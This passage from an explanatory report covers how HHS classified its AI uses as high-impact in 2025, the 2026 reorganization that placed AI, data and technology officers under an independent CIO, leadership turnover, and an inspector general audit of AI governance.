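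Only two of the 447 uses were high-impact. ACF was planning a tool to verify the identity of adults who apply to sponsor an unaccompanied child, and CMS was testing an identity-checking system for work on eligibility. The high-impact share was 59% at Veterans Affairs, 36% at Justice and 23% at Homeland Security, according to FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS's AI uses are 'high impact'*. NASA had one such use out of 425, but most of its AI was for research.

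None of the four tools that HHS had flagged in 2024 was on the high-impact list. The family-separation tool was now one of 13 uses that HHS presumed to be high-impact but then decided were not, so it left the stricter category without a waiver, an extension or a shutdown. HHS said the tool was "narrowly focused on extracting key data points" and that its output was not a principal basis for any significant decision.

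The explanation is plausible, since people check the output and the tool does not decide where a child goes. But people were already checking the output in 2024, when HHS called the tool safety-impacting under a very similar test. If the software misses a fact about a parent and the reviewer does not notice, the mistake could still affect where the child is placed.

HHS had a somewhat better case for ACF's other tool. In the 2024 entry, *Triaging Notice of Concern Submissions*, AI was to recommend which child safety reports staff should read first. A very similar 2025 entry mentions only extracting data and checking that forms are complete. If ACF dropped the ranking, the tool became less risky.

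The opposite seems to have happened at HRSA. The *Scholarship Insight* entry in HHS's 2024 inventory describes software that would analyze applicants' essays for human graders "without replacing human judgment". FedScoop reported that by 2025 the plan was for AI to "do the first cut at scoring". The software's planned role in the decision had grown, but HHS no longer presumed that it was high-impact.

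OMB's test is part of the problem. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policy, said in FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* that it can be very hard to tell whether AI is a "principal basis" for a decision that a person also helps make. She thought it would be much easier to ask whether the AI was part of the decision at all. Anex-Ries suspected that HHS was using the "principal basis" wording to avoid the safeguards. HHS did not answer FedScoop's questions about how it classified its systems.

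The CIO's return to the AI job does not by itself explain these decisions. HHS had also flagged very few AI uses under Tripathi, and by 2025 the administration, the rules and most of the senior officials had changed.

The 2025 inventory was also harder to check. Agencies report on themselves, and Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* warns that some offices are unsure what to include. HHS described many of its uses in more detail than other agencies did, but only one entry indicated where to find a privacy impact assessment. HHS also left out the ID numbers that link a tool's entries from year to year, so the family-separation tool is easy to find in both inventories only because ACF kept the same title for it.

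## The reversal of March 2026 and what followed

On March 31, 2026, HHS announced that the chief technology, AI and data officers would move from ASTP/ONC back to the CIO's office. The change brought the organization chart into line with the work Clark Minor was already doing as CIO and acting CAIO. Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. signed two Federal Register notices to carry it out. The first, published on April 1, reorganized ONC. The second, published on April 3, reorganized the CIO's office and changed the CAIO's position more than a simple reversal would have.

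### A narrower ONC

The April 1 notice, HHS's *Statement of Organization, Functions, and Delegations of Authority* (2026), abolished the title of Assistant Secretary for Technology Policy and restored the name ONC. It also removed the CTO, CAIO and CDO from the office without specifying where they would go.

Kennedy replaced every component on ONC's old organization chart with three new ones, so the office did not simply return to its earlier form. The Immediate Office of the National Coordinator now includes a chief operating officer, who manages ONC's finances and internal operations. The Office of Programs and Implementation writes policy and regulations and works with other agencies. The Office of Standards, Certification, and Analysis runs the certification program and develops testing tools. The National Coordinator still has to coordinate health IT initiatives across HHS programs and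 align the department's investments in them.

In GovCIO Media & Research's *HHS Restores ONC, Keeps Key Health IT Programs Intact*, an ONC spokesperson said "our programs and priorities aren't changing." That was probably true for the people who write data standards and certify software. The 2024 reorganization had added to ONC's work without changing its powers over the industry, so undoing it did not change them either.

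### A stronger CIO

The CIO gained independence as well as three officers. The CIO's office had been part of the office of the Assistant Secretary for Administration (ASA) both before and after the 2024 reorganization. In the April 3 notice, which has the same title as the other notice, HHS made the CIO's office an independent organization reporting directly to the Secretary and Deputy Secretary.

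The CAIO now reports to the CIO, which leaves one official between the CAIO and the Secretary, down from two under both earlier arrangements. The change also partly met Micky Tripathi's objection to treating technology as an administrative cost, although Kennedy did it by moving the CIO out of administration.

The CAIO's office (OCAIO) also got a written list of functions, which the 2024 notice had not given it. OCAIO is to lead AI strategy and governance across HHS, write policies and guidance on responsible use, help plan and introduce new AI, and work AI into the department's rules for managing data and technology. The list still does not include the inventory, risk decisions or waivers, for which OCAIO continues to depend on OMB's memorandum M-25-21.

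Kennedy delegated the authority for all of these functions to the CIO, not the CAIO. A future CAIO will therefore be closer to the Secretary in the reporting chain than Meghan Dierks was, but will report to the official who runs the department's systems and wants them in use.

It is less clear whether HHS returned the 405(d) cybersecurity program to the CIO. According to GovCIO, HHS had moved the program in 2024 to the Office of Critical Infrastructure Protection, part of the Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response (ASPR). HHS's 2026 press release lists a shift of "specific cybersecurity functions" away from the CIO among the changes it was reversing, and 405(d) is the obvious candidate. But HHS did not name the program in the press release or in either notice, and neither notice changes ASPR's functions. The April 3 notice assigns the CIO's security office to support cybersecurity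 coordination and information sharing for the health sector, which sounds like 405(d)'s work, but the office could do that without running the program.

### The arguments for moving back

HHS (2026) gave two main reasons for the change in the press release. It would reinforce the CIO's statutory responsibility for the department's IT, cybersecurity and data, and it would let ONC concentrate on health IT policy, standards and certification. Minor added that with the three officers "under one roof", HHS could move faster on shared platforms and protect its systems better.

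According to Federal News Network, HHS's leaders never fully supported the Federal IT Acquisition Reform Act's provision on CIO authority. In 2014 they told OMB and Congress that giving the department's CIO control of every IT project would not work. But that objection was mostly about IT in general, which had remained the CIO's responsibility in 2024.

Minor's practical argument is better. OCAIO had planned to enforce its rules partly through the CIO's security approvals, and the move put OCAIO and the CIO in one organization. But Minor argued mainly from speed and security, and did not claim that the old structure had let risky AI through.

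An HHS source quoted anonymously by Federal News Network called the 2024 design "dumb" because it was "mixing internal operations with an organization that is healthcare-sector facing". Tripathi had started from the same distinction in 2024 but concluded that AI strategy belonged in the outward-facing office. His argument is strongest for AI policy for the health sector, while the source's is strongest for the AI systems that HHS runs for itself. Together they support having two offices, which is roughly what HHS set up.

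Neither argument came with much evidence. FedScoop's *HHS reverses Biden-era reorganization of top AI, data, tech roles* reports that a spokesperson did not respond when asked what specific problems the old structure had caused. Turnover would have made the question hard to answer anyway, since Kristen Honey was the only one of the three officials named in January 2025 still in her job.

### Two offices for two kinds of AI

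The CAIO is now responsible for AI that HHS uses, and ONC leads coordination on AI in clinical care. The April 3 notice formally gives OCAIO its assignment. ONC's assignment appears in the press release, but the list of functions in ONC's own notice does not mention AI. ONC can probably do the work under its general duty to coordinate health IT policy, but another agency that disagreed could point out that no formal document had put ONC in charge.

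The division also predated the notices. In December 2025, the Deputy Secretary's office and ASTP/ONC asked the public how HHS could speed up the use of AI in clinical care. ONC's *HHS Wants Your Ideas to Accelerate AI in Clinical Care* described the request as a complement to the department's AI strategy, which dealt with HHS's own operations. HHS's *Request for Information* (2025) reports 7,330 public comments.

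Thomas Keane, the National Coordinator, opened an event on the results on June 25, 2026. *HHS details takeaways from sweeping AI request for information* (Olsen, 2026) reports that respondents wanted HHS to coordinate its AI strategy across agencies and help health care organizations introduce, govern and evaluate AI tools. The department accepted much of this. *HHS Vows to Prioritize Guidance, Coordination for AI Adoption in Clinical Care* (Bennet, 2026) lists the department's priorities, which include clearer standards, better guidance and closer coordination, including with the Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health, which funds ambitious medical research.

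The comment period closed on February 23, five weeks before the reversal, so the request for coordination was not a complaint about the split. When respondents wrote, one office still had formal responsibility for both kinds of AI. Their answers suggest that ASTP/ONC had not made HHS's position on clinical AI look coherent to outsiders, but they cannot show whether the new arrangement does any better.

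The division of work between the two offices has also been unclear in practice. Arman Sharma, the deputy CAIO, spoke about the results of the request too, although he works for the CIO and the subject was clinical care. In July 2026, HHS described him on its leadership page as working across the Divisions to enable adoption of AI in "the health and human services sector", which extends well beyond the department's own systems. Some overlap may be useful, since a hospital and an HHS program can buy the same product. But a company with a question about clinical AI could reasonably take it to either office.

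On September 8, 2026, HHS announced four senior appointments at FDA, including Jared Seehafer as the agency's first deputy commissioner for technology and AI. Seehafer, a technology executive, had advised FDA since August 2025. He sets strategy on technology, software and AI for the whole agency (Edwards, 2026, *Jared Seehafer Named FDA Deputy Commissioner for Tech & AI*). HHS linked the post both to modernizing government systems and to regulation suited to new technology. FDA therefore gave one senior official a role in both its internal AI tools and the AI products it regulates, five months after the department had divided these two kinds of work between two offices. The two arrangements may be consistent, since both kinds of work call for some of the same expertise at FDA, but they show that HHS has no settled view on whether the two jobs belong together.

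The large Divisions were meanwhile making their own plans for clinical AI. In August, FDA published a discussion paper on what it called the "unique risks" of generative AI in patient care (Reuter, 2026, *FDA seeks feedback on generative AI regulations*). Clinical AI was also becoming a top priority at CMS, according to *At CTA event, federal health officials outline AI ambitions* (Landi, 2026). ONC's coordination works only if those agencies choose to cooperate.

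ONC has also been giving up its direct control. In October 2026 it finalized the HTI-5 rule, proposed the previous December, which drops HTI-1's requirements for predictive tools in certified records software. These include the 31 "source attributes" that Nonalgorithmic describes, such as who paid for a tool and what data it learned from. ONC set most of the rule to take effect 60 days after publication on October 28, and a few parts on January 1, 2027, so it was not yet in force in early December.

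### Who runs AI at HHS now

The new structure depends heavily on the CIO, and HHS has had trouble keeping one. Minor, who took over in May 2025, was the tenth CIO in nine years by Federal News Network's count. In February 2026, six of the eight top officials in the CIO's office held at least one of their roles in an acting capacity, according to Nextgov/FCW's *HHS IT leadership experiences additional shakeup* (2026).

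Minor left the post within four months of the reversal. By July 28, HHS's leadership page listed David Hong, the principal deputy CIO, as acting CIO. It showed the CTO post as vacant and had no entry for a CAIO. *David Hong Named Acting CIO at HHS After Clark Minor Exit* (Jamison, 2026) reported that Minor would stay on as an adviser. Hong had previously led data and AI work at the Department of Homeland Security's intelligence office and held senior posts at Microsoft and Capital One.

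As of November 12, Hong was both acting CIO and the department's acting top AI official, according to FedScoop's *Patrick Newbold to depart as top CMS tech official* (2026). The CAIO formally reports to the CIO, so Hong was reporting to himself, as Tripathi had once joked about doing. HHS had promised a "unified team" of technology, AI and data chiefs under the CIO, but it still had no CTO and no separate CAIO.

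The Divisions had leadership gaps too, with acting CIOs in the spring at FDA, NIH, CDC and the Health Resources and Services Administration. CDC still had one in November, when Patrick Newbold, the CIO of CMS, was about to leave after two years. CMS had often said that about 80% of its staff used AI tools. A department-level AI office needs a contact in each Division who knows what these tools are doing, and that relationship is harder to build when the people keep changing.

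### The April 3 deadline

M-25-21's deadline for high-impact AI fell three days after HHS announced the reversal, on the day the CIO's office became independent. OMB had set the deadline a year earlier, and HHS did not mention it in the press release or the notices. The timing does not show that the deadline and the reorganization were related.

It is not publicly known whether HHS met the deadline. For its article *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done. The Department of Labor said it had paused or ended any use that did not meet the requirements. Veterans Affairs published an inventory with the risk practices filled in for 90 high-impact uses already in service. HHS, Justice, Commerce and Transportation did not reply and had not posted updated inventories. In June, HHS's inventory page still listed January 29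 as its last review date.

HHS may have had very little to do by the deadline, which applied to AI in service, because it had listed both of its high-impact uses as not yet deployed. Its silence does not mean that it missed the deadline. However, FedScoop found that one of the two, an identity-checking tool at CMS, was already part of a system for eligibility workers, and that a contractor had begun using it in 2024, according to HHS's own description. If CMS was relying on the tool for real cases, it had to follow the minimum practices or obtain a waiver. HHS has not explained the discrepancy.

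Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy and Technology had limited sympathy for agencies still struggling to report progress. He said they had been working on very similar requirements since March 2024.

On July 2, 2026, HHS's inspector general, who investigates the department independently of its managers, announced an audit of its AI governance. The auditors will examine whether HHS has set up governance for developing and introducing AI that meets federal and departmental requirements, according to HHS OIG's *Audit of HHS Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They can ask for the internal records behind the inventory, including HHS's reasons for considering so few of its systems high-impact.
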